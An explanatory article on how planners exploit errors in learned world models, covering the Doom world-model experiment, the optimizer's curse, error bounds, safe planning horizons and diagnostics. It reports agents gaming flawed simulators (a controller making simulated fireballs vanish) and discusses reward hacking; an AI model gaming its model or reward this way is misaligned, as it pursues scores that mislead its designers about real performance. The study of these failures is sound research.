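# How planners exploit errors in their learned world models, and what robust control offers against it

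## Learned world models, planners and model exploitation

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. The system may be a robot arm, a car in traffic or a video game. A planner searches for actions that the model predicts will have good outcomes. Every learned model makes some errors, and the search cannot distinguish a good action from one whose outcome is worse than the model predicts. Machine learning researchers call it model exploitation when a planner chooses actions because the model wrongly predicts that they will turn out well.

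Control engineers, whose methods are used in autopilots and industrial robots, have worked with imperfect models for much longer. In robust control, a branch of the field, they design controllers that work for every system in a stated range around the model. It is less clear how much of this carries over to neural-network world models with millions or billions of parameters.

### What the model learns

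A world model is trained on a log of transitions, each recording a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions come close to the recorded next states, usually by reducing the average squared error or, if the model outputs probabilities, by increasing the probability it assigns to those states.

When the state is a camera image, many systems first compress it. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks together. An encoder turns each frame into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and a predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. If training minimised only prediction error, the encoder could map every frame to the same point, which would make the predictor always right but the model useless. A second term in the training objective therefore pushes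 the latent states towards a bell-curve distribution. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, from recordings without any reward or task label. The recordings need not show skilled behaviour, provided they "sufficiently cover the environment dynamics". Coverage matters because the training objective counts errors only on recorded transitions, so no data constrain the predictions the model makes elsewhere.

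*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "world model" to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943 and to the control theory of the 1970s. It restricts the term to models that predict how the future changes with the robot's actions, which excludes video generators that produce plausible futures without predicting the effects of those actions.

A rollout is a trajectory predicted by repeatedly feeding the model's predictions back into it. In decision-time planning, the system uses rollouts to search through action sequences before it acts, as V-JEPA 2-AC does for robot arms. Engineers can also use rollouts to train a policy, a function from states to actions, as Dreamer 4 does for Minecraft. The finished policy acts without the model, so the search takes computation once, during training, rather than at every decision. Both methods search for behavior that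 the model predicts will do well, so both can select behavior that only looks good because the model is wrong.

### How a planner searches

The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a common planner for world models. When the goal is an image, the encoder turns it into a latent state g, and CEM runs as follows.

1. Start with a bell-curve distribution over action sequences as long as the planning horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead.
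2. Draw a batch of sequences from it, say 300.
3. Roll each one out through the world model to a predicted final state ẑ.
4. Give each a cost, ½‖ẑ − g‖², half the squared distance between predicted end and goal.
5. Keep the cheapest, say 30, known as the elites.
6. Move the distribution's mean and variance to those of the elites, and go back to step 2.

Each round narrows the distribution around action sequences that score well on the model. In the experiments of *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), the planner runs three rounds, and the robot carries out the first block of actions from the final mean. The planner then searches again, starting from the previous solution shifted forward by one block.

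*Bilinear World Models* (2026) points out that CEM treats the model as a black box, using its predicted costs but not their derivatives. A gradient planner uses the derivatives too. It rolls out a candidate action sequence, works backwards through the rollout to compute how the predicted cost L would change with a small change in each action, and takes a small step that reduces L, a ← a − η∇L(a), where η sets the step size. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans this way, but maximizes predicted reward instead of minimizing a cost. Gradient planners can work with far fewer rollouts, but they rely on the model's derivatives as well as its values, and the usual training objective fits only the values.

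### The Doom experiment

The best-known case of model exploitation is in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The work is now dated, and its predictor has only 1.7 million parameters, but few later papers show the failure so plainly.

Ha and Schmidhuber's task was a level of the shooting game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average above 750 over 100 runs. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and used them to train two networks. The first compresses each frame into 64 numbers. The second, a recurrent network, keeps a running memory and predicts the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. Together the networks could simulate the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a controller with only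 1,088 parameters entirely inside this simulation, using an evolutionary method that tries many variants and creates new ones from the best.

In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. The real game has no such move. Ha and Schmidhuber partly blame the controller's access to the recurrent network's hidden memory, which is rather like letting a player read the game engine's internal state while looking for cheats.

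Their remedy was to make the simulation more random. The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the simulation samples from it. At a low temperature the simulated game is almost deterministic, while at a high one the fireballs fly erratically and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested each one in the real game.

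| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.1, shown in the top row, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, because the sampling no longer reaches the outcomes in which a fireball appears. Any policy would score nearly 2,100 there, so the score doesn't show that the controller learned to exploit the model. The learned policy did slightly worse in the real game than random play. With the vanishing fireballs, however, the controller had to find the particular movements that made the model fail. Both failures produce a high predicted score and a poor real one.

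More randomness helps because tricks that depend on the model's exact response stop working reliably, so dodging becomes the better strategy. At a setting of 1.15, the agent survived longer in the real game than in its training world and beat the previous best reported score of 820. At higher settings, the simulated game was too hard for the agent to learn much. Scores varied widely around these averages, and 1.15 can't be identified as the right setting from the model alone, only from the last column, which requires runs in the real game.

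Nobody in particular coined the term "model exploitation". Ha and Schmidhuber wrote of "cheating" the world model. Janner, Fu and colleagues already used "model exploitation" as a set phrase in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), and the survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used it as a section heading.

### A wrong model and a wrong goal

Model exploitation resembles reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way the designer did not want because the score poorly captures the goal. In the Doom experiment, the score rewarded survival, which was what the designers wanted, but the model's predictions of how monsters behave were wrong. If the score had instead counted fireballs dodged, even an agent playing the real game with perfect predictions might have provoked the monsters into firing more.

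*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) sets the two definitions side by side. Write J(π, T) for the total reward that a policy π can expect when the world follows the dynamics T. Two dynamics T and T′, one real and one learned, are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite order:

J(π, T) > J(π′, T) and J(π′, T′) > J(π, T′).

The definition of reward hacking keeps the dynamics fixed and replaces T and T′ with the intended and stated reward functions. Only the ranking of policies matters, and a model with large numerical errors may still rank every policy correctly. The same paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable once the set of policies is large. It also finds that, for any case of model exploitation, one can construct a false reward that misranks the same two policies in the real world. The converse does not hold. If reward depends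 only on which button the agent presses, a wrong reward can still mislead, but an error about the dynamics cannot, because the dynamics do not affect the score.

The practical difference between model exploitation and reward hacking appears when the chosen plan runs on the real system. If the planner has exploited errors in its model, the measured score is lower than the predicted one. With reward hacking, the two scores can match exactly even though the plan doesn't do what the designer wanted.

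### Older roots in control

Engineers had met the problem well before 2018. Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, simulated a cart that must move quickly to a target without dropping the upright pole it carries. A plan that treated a model fitted to 50 data points as correct worked from 12 units away but crashed from further out, because the best path on the model "strays far from the region of the data". Schneider then had the planner average over the outcomes consistent with the data. Starting 17 units away, this version kept the pole up, at first by hardly letting it tilt. The controller became less cautious as each run added data, and its cost fell from 12,393 to 6,270 over three trials. The idea of a cautionary term came from dual control, a branch of control theory that weighs acting well now against learning about the system.

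Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, called this problem "model bias". They wrote that a single fitted function makes essentially arbitrary predictions away from its training data, "claimed with full confidence". Their method fits a distribution over functions and carries the resulting uncertainty through the whole predicted trajectory. It learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. Ha and Schmidhuber, who knew this work, judged that uncertainty estimates help but do not fully solve the problem.

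### Where such systems run now

The most widely deployed example is *openpilot 0.11*, driver-assistance software that comma.ai released in 2026. Its driving policy learned entirely inside a world model. The world model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. The company says that policies trained in its earlier hand-coded simulators learned to exploit simulation artifacts, and that a policy will not do this as long as it is smaller than the simulator.

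The Doom experiment is evidence against that rule, because its controller had only 1,088 parameters against the predictor's 1.7 million and still exploited the predictor's errors. comma.ai's training method is a more likely protection. The policy learns to reproduce actions that the world model proposes, under added noise, so it does not search freely for whatever scores highest.

Robot arms and hands more often plan at decision time. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) combines camera and touch data, uses CEM to find actions that lead to a goal image, and carries out the best sequence on a real robot. Maes and colleagues also plan with CEM, in simulated tasks such as pushing a block into place, and report planning up to 48 times faster than with world models built on large pretrained vision networks. Faster rollouts make it practical to plan more often and search more extensively, though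 the benefit of searching more is less clear when the model is wrong.

### The control engineer's vocabulary

Model mismatch is any difference between what the model predicts and what the real system (the "plant" in control engineering) does. For example, a cart may weigh 0.8 kilograms when the model assumes 0.7, or a joint that the model treats as rigid may flex. An interval can bound the weight error because only one number is wrong, but the missing flex is an error in the form of the model and is harder to bound. Mismatch alone is not exploitation. It may affect states that no good plan visits, or shift the predictions for all actions equally and leave the choice between them unchanged.

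Closed-loop control uses feedback, which means measuring what the system does and correcting the action accordingly, while open-loop control carries out a fixed sequence of actions without measuring the result. Engineers value feedback because it makes the output less sensitive to errors in the gain, the change in output per unit change in input. Let the output y be the gain G times the gap between the desired value r and y itself, so that y = rG/(1 + G). With G = 100 the output is 0.990r. If the real gain is only half that, the output is still 0.980r, while in open loop it would have dropped by half. Too high a gain can cause growing oscillations when strong corrections arrive late. Feedback of this kind also only keeps the system on its plan, so if the plan aims at a state that the model wrongly rates as good, the corrections take the system there more reliably.

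System identification is the building of dynamic models from measured inputs and outputs. Schneider's first step did this on a small scale, by pushing the cart with random forces for ten steps of 0.1 seconds, repeating the run, and fitting a linear model to the 20 resulting points. Training a world model is the same activity on a far larger scale, except that an engineer identifying a system tends to choose informative inputs, whereas many world models learn from whatever data someone happened to record.

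Robust control developed from the late 1970s, partly in reaction to methods that computed the best controller for a model but left little margin for error in the model. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, such as all carts weighing between 0.6 and 0.8 kilograms, and looks for a controller with guaranteed stability or performance for every member. The guarantee holds only if the real system lies in the set. A larger set makes that more likely but makes the controller more conservative. The designer can get the interval for a cart from a scale and a data sheet, but has to find the set for a neural network that predicts video some other way.

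Model predictive control (MPC) plans over a horizon, carries out only the first action or actions, takes a new measurement, and plans again. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe this feedback as essential for adapting to unexpected changes. Maes and colleagues use MPC because prediction errors accumulate as a rollout grows longer, and each new measurement resets the starting point. MPC may also curb exploitation. On one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, *Dream-MPC* reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and tentatively attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at every step. But each new plan comes from the same model, so if the model is wrong about the very next step, the planner can make the same bad choice repeatedly.

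## Why optimizing against a model finds its errors

A planner can choose an overrated plan even if its model's predicted value for each plan is right on average. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan is more likely to be picked if the model overestimates it. The predicted value of the chosen plan is therefore too high on average.

### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reprints their main examples and gives a short proof. Let v(i) be the true value of alternative i and ṽ(i) an unbiased estimate of it. Let i* be the alternative with the highest estimate and i′ the one that is truly best. Then

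ṽ(i*) − v(i*) ≥ ṽ(i*) − v(i′) ≥ ṽ(i′) − v(i′).

The left inequality holds because no true value exceeds v(i′), and the right one holds because no estimate exceeds ṽ(i*). The last expression is the error on one fixed alternative, and this error averages zero. The disappointment, ṽ(i*) − v(i*), therefore averages at least zero.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, every alternative has a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two alternatives, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing at a slowing rate as the planner considers more alternatives.

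Expected disappointment is greatest when the alternatives have equal true values. If three alternatives are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced to a mistake in the simulation. With values of −2, 0 and 2, the choice is right 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21. Disappointment alone doesn't prove that a decision was bad, because an overrated plan can still be the best one available.

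Errors do less harm when all the alternatives share them. Suppose two alternatives are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks an overestimated alternative. If the errors always coincide, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. A network's errors on similar action sequences tend to be similar, so choosing among three hundred variations on one motion should lead to less disappointment than choosing among three hundred alternatives with independent errors.

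### A choice among a hundred plans

A world model's errors also differ in size, since the model is usually more accurate near its training data. Suppose a planner chooses among 100 plans that are all truly worth 0. Ninety stay near the data, where the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten go far from it, where the standard deviation is 1. All the errors are independent and have mean zero.

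The chance that every estimate in a group falls below some level c is the product of the individual chances. Write Φ for the cumulative bell curve, so that Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve draw falls below x. Then

P(all 90 near estimates < c) = Φ(c/0.1)⁹⁰ and P(all 10 far estimates < c) = Φ(c)¹⁰.

By the first formula, the best near estimate is typically about 0.25 and almost never above 0.4. The planner chooses a near plan only if all ten far estimates fall below the best near estimate. When that estimate is c = 0.25, the chance of this is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.006, so the planner picks a far plan more than 99% of the time, although far plans make up only a tenth of the candidates. The winning estimate averages 1.54, as in Smith and Winkler's example with ten alternatives, but the plan is worth 0. If all 100 plans had been near the data, the average overestimate would have been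 0.25.

So far the planner has lost nothing, because all the plans are equally good. Now suppose the far plans are actually worth −1. The planner still picks a far plan whenever at least one of the ten errors exceeds about 1.25, which happens with probability 1 − 0.894¹⁰, or about 0.67. In about two-thirds of decisions, then, it loses a full unit of value by picking a plan that the model overestimates.

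Smith and Winkler propose mixing each estimate with a prior belief about the true value, giving less weight to noisier estimates. Suppose the planner in the first version of the example assumes that true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Using Bayes' rule, it then multiplies each near estimate by 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.5 and each far estimate by 0.1²/(0.1² + 1²), about 0.01. A far estimate of 1.54 shrinks to 0.015 and a near one of 0.25 to about 0.12, so the planner chooses the near plan. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probability distributions. For a world model, that means knowing how large the errors are where there are no data.

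Real planners also search in rounds, which strengthens the selection. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that an optimizer repeatedly concentrates its evaluations on action sequences where the learned error is favorable. In CEM, a plan that enters the elites because of a favorable error shifts the next batch of candidates towards itself. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restates the curse for autonomous driving.

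The curse is hard to separate from other causes of a measured gap between prediction and outcome. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the predicted return of each executed plan with its actual return. Every planner overestimated the return, by about 2.1 with a 10-step horizon and about 2.5 with 30 steps. The purely gradient-based planner overestimated slightly more than the others at the longer horizons, but combining gradients with sampling showed no sign of more exploitation than sampling alone. Much of the overestimate probably comes from the value beyond the horizon, which the planners estimate and add to the predicted return. Training deliberately fitted that estimate towards the upper end of the observed returns, so it would be too high even without any search.

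### How much a wrong choice can cost

The optimizer's curse concerns averages. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, bound the worst that can happen in a single choice. Let D(u) be the true cost of a plan u and D̂(u) its predicted cost, so that lower is better. The planner carries out û, the plan with the lowest predicted cost, while the truly best plan is u*. Let g be the largest gap |D̂(u) − D(u)| over all the candidate plans. Then

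D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g.

The outer steps use the definition of g, once for each plan. The middle step holds because the planner found no plan with a lower predicted cost than û. The planner's loss, D(û) − D(u*), is therefore at most 2g.

No smaller multiple of g would bound the loss in every case. Suppose the best plan costs 10, another costs 12, and the model predicts 11 for both. Each prediction is off by only 1, but the planner may choose the worse plan and lose 2.

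The proof assumes that the search finds the plan with the lowest predicted cost. If the search instead returns a plan whose predicted cost is s above that minimum, the bound becomes 2g + s. A more extensive search reduces s, but it can make the result worse overall because it may also add candidates, which can increase g but not reduce it.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Engineers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error on recorded data held back from training. That average reveals little about g, because a single badly misjudged plan among a million can set the maximum while hardly changing the mean, and the planner searches for just such a plan.

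The planner also visits different states from those in the recordings. You et al. compare the model's average squared error on the data with its average on the states that the planner's candidates reach. If the candidates reach no state more than w times as often as the data do, the planner's average is at most w times the data average. With w = 100, the error on the planner's states could be a hundred times larger than a validation error that looks acceptable. Once the candidates reach states that the data do not cover at all, there is no bound, because a model can predict every recorded transition perfectly and still be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere.

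You and colleagues go further and conclude that the correlation between validation error and success must fall to zero. That doesn't follow, because even without a guaranteed bound, the two errors could still tend to fall together in networks that people actually train. Only experiments can settle whether they do.

Their own experiments used small latent world models with CEM as the planner on two simulated tasks, moving between two rooms and pushing a block. On the pushing task, three models that differed only in their random seed had validation losses of 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was only 0.024. A score for how well predicted rollouts matched real ones, measured on trajectories within the planner's reach, had a rank correlation of 0.62 with success. Within one training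 run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss succeeded 90% of the time, while the checkpoint from one epoch earlier succeeded 98% of the time.

The two correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each setting had only three seeds and the losses were so close together that even a real relationship would have been hard to see. When You and colleagues selected models by the planner-side score, the results were no better than when they selected by success. Training on multi-step rollouts raised success on the pushing task from 84.7% to 91.3%, although by their theory it should have made no difference. They attribute part of the rise to one weak seed.

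*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel on the two-room task, covers a much wider range of accuracy, with three checkpoints that differ sevenfold in one-step error. Over short horizons, the checkpoints with lower error planned better. At the longer horizon, the two most accurate did worse than random actions, and choosing by validation error would have meant picking the worst of the three. Three checkpoints on one task are also a small sample, but the result suggests that validation error is informative over a few steps and becomes misleading as the rollout gets longer.

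An average also mixes errors that affect the decision with errors that don't. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tests this by adding controlled amounts of noise to either the task-relevant or the irrelevant parts of a model's state. Among 48 such models, some pairs had total errors within 1% of each other but success rates 60 percentage points apart. Success changed only when the noise on the relevant parts changed. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) likewise finds that improvements in planning follow a decision-based measure more closely than they follow prediction error.

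### Errors for and against a plan

An error that makes a plan look too good has different consequences from one that makes it look too bad. Starting again from the fact that D̂(û) ≤ D̂(u*), You and colleagues derive

D(û) − D(u*) ≤ [D̂(u*) − D(u*)] + [D(û) − D̂(û)].

The left bracket is how much the model overestimates the cost of the best plan, and the right bracket is how much it underestimates the cost of the chosen plan. The paper calls a bad plan with a low predicted cost a "hole", and states that only underestimates of cost affect the planner's loss.

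Their formula doesn't quite support that, because overstating the cost of the best plan can also raise the loss. The asymmetry arises because bad plans far outnumber good ones. Say 20 plans out of 1,000 are good. If the model makes one of them look bad, the planner takes another and loses little. Such errors make the planner miss out altogether only if the model underrates all 20, whereas a single error that makes one of the 980 bad plans look good is enough to mislead it. Pessimistic errors also cause no disappointment, since the planner does not carry out the plans they affect.

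Errors that make good plans look bad become serious when all the good plans depend on the same event. In one experiment in *Not All Errors Matter*, an agent has to fetch a key. A model trained on random movement had small errors in every part of the state, but it never predicted that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up, so every successful plan looked useless. The agent wandered back and forth in one room for the whole episode. With a model that had noise only in irrelevant parts of the state, the agent succeeded 97% of the time. The failure was as bad as those exploitation usually causes, but it didn't happen because the planner chose a plan the model overrated.

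You et al. also show that if a model is linear everywhere, its predicted squared distance to the goal is shaped like a single bowl, with no false minima where the planner could get stuck. This protection is limited, because if the real system is nonlinear, the bottom of the bowl may itself be in the wrong place.

### How errors grow along a rollout

A planner scores whole rollouts, so g depends on how one-step errors build up. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on controlling quadrotor drones, explains that after the first step, the model makes each prediction from a predicted state that is already slightly off. Each step therefore adds a new error to the old one, which the dynamics have also acted on. Machine learning researchers call this compounding error.

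Suppose that each step adds an error of at most ε, and that the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L per step. The error e then obeys e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε. Starting from zero, after H steps,

e(H) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same growth rate. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1, because the system shrinks old errors faster than the model adds new ones. Errors grow in a system like a falling pole and shrink in one like a ball rolling to rest in a bowl.

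Measurements show both patterns. *SmallWorlds* (2025) ran several world models for increasing numbers of steps in simple simulated environments. One, MoSim, was accurate at first, but its error then grew exponentially. The errors of the other three grew much less, and on a task with a spinning object the error even fell, probably because the object came to rest. But the paper suggests that these three models may gradually lose information about where the rollout began and rely on general knowledge of the dynamics. Such a model could give similar predictions for quite different plans, even if its error curve is flat.

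Designers can also limit the growth through the network's architecture. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), the model predicts the change in state at each step, and a normalization layer caps the size of that change. The predicted state can therefore drift from its starting point only in proportion to the number of steps. This cap, together with a group of 100 separately trained models (earlier work typically used about five), made long rollouts workable. The cap keeps predictions from exploding, but predictions within a plausible range can still be wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several such measures and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

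Compounding errors make the optimizer's curse worse. If longer rollouts double the spread of errors among the far plans in the example above, the expected disappointment also doubles.

### The simulation lemma

The stretching factor L applies when states are points in space. For models that output probabilities over a finite list of states, the corresponding result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration in reinforcement learning. It bounds how much a given policy's value can differ between the real system and the model.

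Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of each later step. The effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), is also the largest possible total discounted reward. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. If the model's rewards are exact, the original lemma bounds the difference in value by h(h − 1)δ.

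The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a new mistake can occur at every step, and each mistake can lose the reward at all later steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the bound overstates the damage for long horizons. The standard proof allows the model to misplace an additional share δ of the probability at every step, so the misplaced total eventually exceeds 1.

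They track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the remaining overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − δ)^t is left. With δ = 0.01, that is 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. The overlap shrinks towards zero but cannot go below it. Summing the rewards on this basis gives

B = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

For h = 100 and δ = 0.01, the original bound is 99 out of a possible 100, and the new one is about 50. For h = 1,000, the original bound is 9,990, which is useless because no value can exceed 1,000, and the new one is 909.

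A two-state example shows that the bound B cannot be improved. In the real system, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it slips with probability δ at each step into a state with no reward and no exit. The agent's values in the two systems differ by exactly B.

The lemma compares how a single policy performs in the model and in the real environment, but a planner chooses among many policies. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the model falls short of the truly best one by at most 2B, by the same reasoning that gives the twice-the-gap bound for plans.

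### Reversed rankings

The bounds so far concern the size of a model's errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead defines exploitation as a model ranking two policies in the wrong order. It uses gradients to prove that nearly every imperfect model does this for some pair of policies.

In this argument, a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. The policy's real value, J, and its value in the model, Ĵ, change smoothly with these probabilities. At any policy, each value has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change v to the probabilities raises J and lowers Ĵ. Such a v can be found by solving the two linear equations ⟨∇J, v⟩ = 1 and ⟨∇Ĵ, v⟩ = −1, or by following ∇J if the gradients are exactly opposed. A small step along v then gives a policy with a higher J but a lower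 Ĵ than a small step the other way.

A model avoids ranking any two policies in the wrong order only if the gradients of its predicted value and the true value point the same way at every policy where neither is zero. Both values are ratios of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so their behavior in any small region determines their behavior everywhere. If the gradients agree throughout even one small region, the model must therefore rank all policies correctly. Any other model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order in every such region, except in degenerate cases where all policies have the same value.

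The argument fails for a finite list of policies, because a policy may have no others close to it. The paper finds no simple condition that guarantees a correct ranking in this case either.

The theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists, not that a planner will find one or that the policy the model ranks highest is bad. The paper extends the result to policies within any chosen distance of the best, but if two policies are both within 0.1 of the best real value, choosing the worse one loses at most 0.1 in real value.

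### The safe horizon

The paper answers part of this objection by setting a tolerance ε and counting only reversals in which both sides differ by more than ε. Suppose that policy π is better than π′ by more than ε in the real system, and worse by more than ε in the model. Adding the two differences and regrouping the terms gives

[J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)] > 2ε.

By the simulation lemma, neither bracket can exceed B. If B is at most ε, then, no such pair exists. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives the longest one with this guarantee, the safe horizon:

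H(ε, δ) = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If the tolerance is 1, the largest reward a single step can give, the formula for the safe horizon reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the model error. The safe horizon is then 11 for δ = 0.01 and about 33 for δ = 0.001.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 | Tolerance as a share of the largest possible total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 24% |
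| 0.01 | 11 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 33 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1% |

A model that is ten times more accurate allows a horizon only about three times longer. Shortening the horizon therefore makes up for a good deal of model error, which is one reason to use it as a safeguard. For quick estimates, the paper gives a slightly stricter rule, h < √(ε/δ), which sets limits of 10 and about 32 in the two worked cases.

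The formula is exact in the sense that some pair of real system and model has a reversal larger than ε just beyond the safe horizon H. In the paper's example, one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state, the other has probability δ of losing that state, and the model swaps the two actions. A planner that looks further ahead than H loses the guarantee but may still choose well, because most models are wrong in less damaging ways.

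### Applying the bounds to a trained world model

The safe horizon assumes a finite number of states, but a latent state is a list of real numbers. This matters because δ doesn't measure how far a prediction is from the true outcome. Suppose a robot arm moves to exactly 10 centimeters and the model predicts exactly 10.001. The two positions differ, so δ is 1, the same as for an error of a meter, and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is 2.

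Randomness in the system reduces this problem. If the outcome varies along one dimension with standard deviation σ, and the model's prediction has the same spread but is off-center by a small distance d, then δ is about 0.4·d/σ. To reach δ = 0.01, the model must place the center to within σ/40. With the same error in each of 100 independent dimensions, δ is about ten times larger. The stretching formula for compounding error suits continuous states better, since a small displacement is only a small error under that formula, but it does not cover reversed rankings. The paper leaves the extension to continuous states for future work.

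A second difficulty is that δ is a maximum over every state and action. If the model is completely wrong about one situation that the agent never meets, δ is still 1. Nobody can determine this maximum from a validation set, for the same reason that average error doesn't bound g. Worst-case bounds can also be very loose, even when every quantity in them is known. You and colleagues tested a computable version of their bound on synthetic systems, where they could calculate everything. In one case, the planner lost 11.9, while the bound was 564.

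A bound based on a model's average error can be useful if another term accounts for where the planner goes. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) bounds the planner's loss using the model's average error on the training data and a measure of how far the learned and optimal planners differ on actions that the data poorly support. The error term excludes any error shared by all actions, since that cannot change the choice between them. This bound is closer to something an engineer could estimate, but it becomes large when the planner tries actions that are rare in the data, which is also where the planner might improve on the behavior in the data.

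How much a reversal matters depends on the task. In two of the three-state examples in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, with an effective horizon of 10, the model reverses the ranking of pairs of policies, by about 0.3 in one example and 2 in the other, out of a possible 10. The paper says that small, rare reversals are unlikely to raise meaningful safety concerns. For a delivery robot choosing between two corridors, a reversal of 0.3 might mean arriving a few seconds late. But if the score gives little weight to collisions, a reversal of the same size could mean that the robot hits a person instead of passing them.

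## Checking whether a failure comes from model exploitation

When a robot that plans with a world model fails, exploitation is only one possible cause. The search may have missed a plan that the model would have scored highly. The model may have underrated every plan that works, as it did for the agent that never fetched its key. Or the score may leave out part of the task. The right repair depends on the cause, because better data won't help a planner that searches badly, and a stronger search can make exploitation worse.

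A sensible first test is to compare the predicted return with the actual return, because this needs little more than logs. Running a different planner on the same model takes another round of trials, replaying the chosen plan requires a trusted simulator, and inspecting the predicted frames or states takes a person's time.

### Comparing predicted and realised returns

Each time the planner commits to a plan, the engineer records its predicted return. This is the sum of the predicted rewards r̂ over a horizon of N steps, discounted by γ per step, plus the learned value V̂ of the final state. The log later supplies the real rewards r from the same step onwards. The return gap is

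(r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ^(N−1)·r̂_(N−1) + γ^N·V̂) − (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

If a failed plan had a low predicted return, the model did not overrate it, and the engineer should look for good plans that the search missed or the model underrated. If the system earned the predicted return and still didn't do the job, the score doesn't capture what the job requires. If the predicted return was much higher than the actual return, the model overrated the plan, which is necessary for exploitation but doesn't prove it.

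A model may overestimate the return of all plans, so the engineer needs to compare its error on the planner's chosen plans with its error on random plans. Suppose random plans have an average predicted return of 5 and earn 4, while the chosen plans have an average predicted return of 12 and earn 6. The model overestimates random plans by 1 and chosen plans by 6, so about 5 of the overestimate appears only in the plans the planner selected. Because of the optimizer's curse, some of that 5 would appear even if the planner always picked the best plan available. To show that the overestimate did harm, the engineer has to find a better plan that the planner did not choose.

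Replanning complicates the comparison because, under MPC, the realised return comes from a series of plans. Later plans can make up for a bad one and hide the overestimate. Running a sample of plans to the end without replanning avoids this.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* applies the test to a simulated robot that drives to a series of goals, in episodes that end at the first collision. The comparison uses only steps at least 299 steps before the end of an episode so that, with a discount of 0.99, the rewards missing from the record carry less than 5% of the weight. The overestimate of about 2 that all the planners shared is large compared with the reward the sampling planners earned, which was about 1 per episode on the easier task and 0.5 on the harder one.

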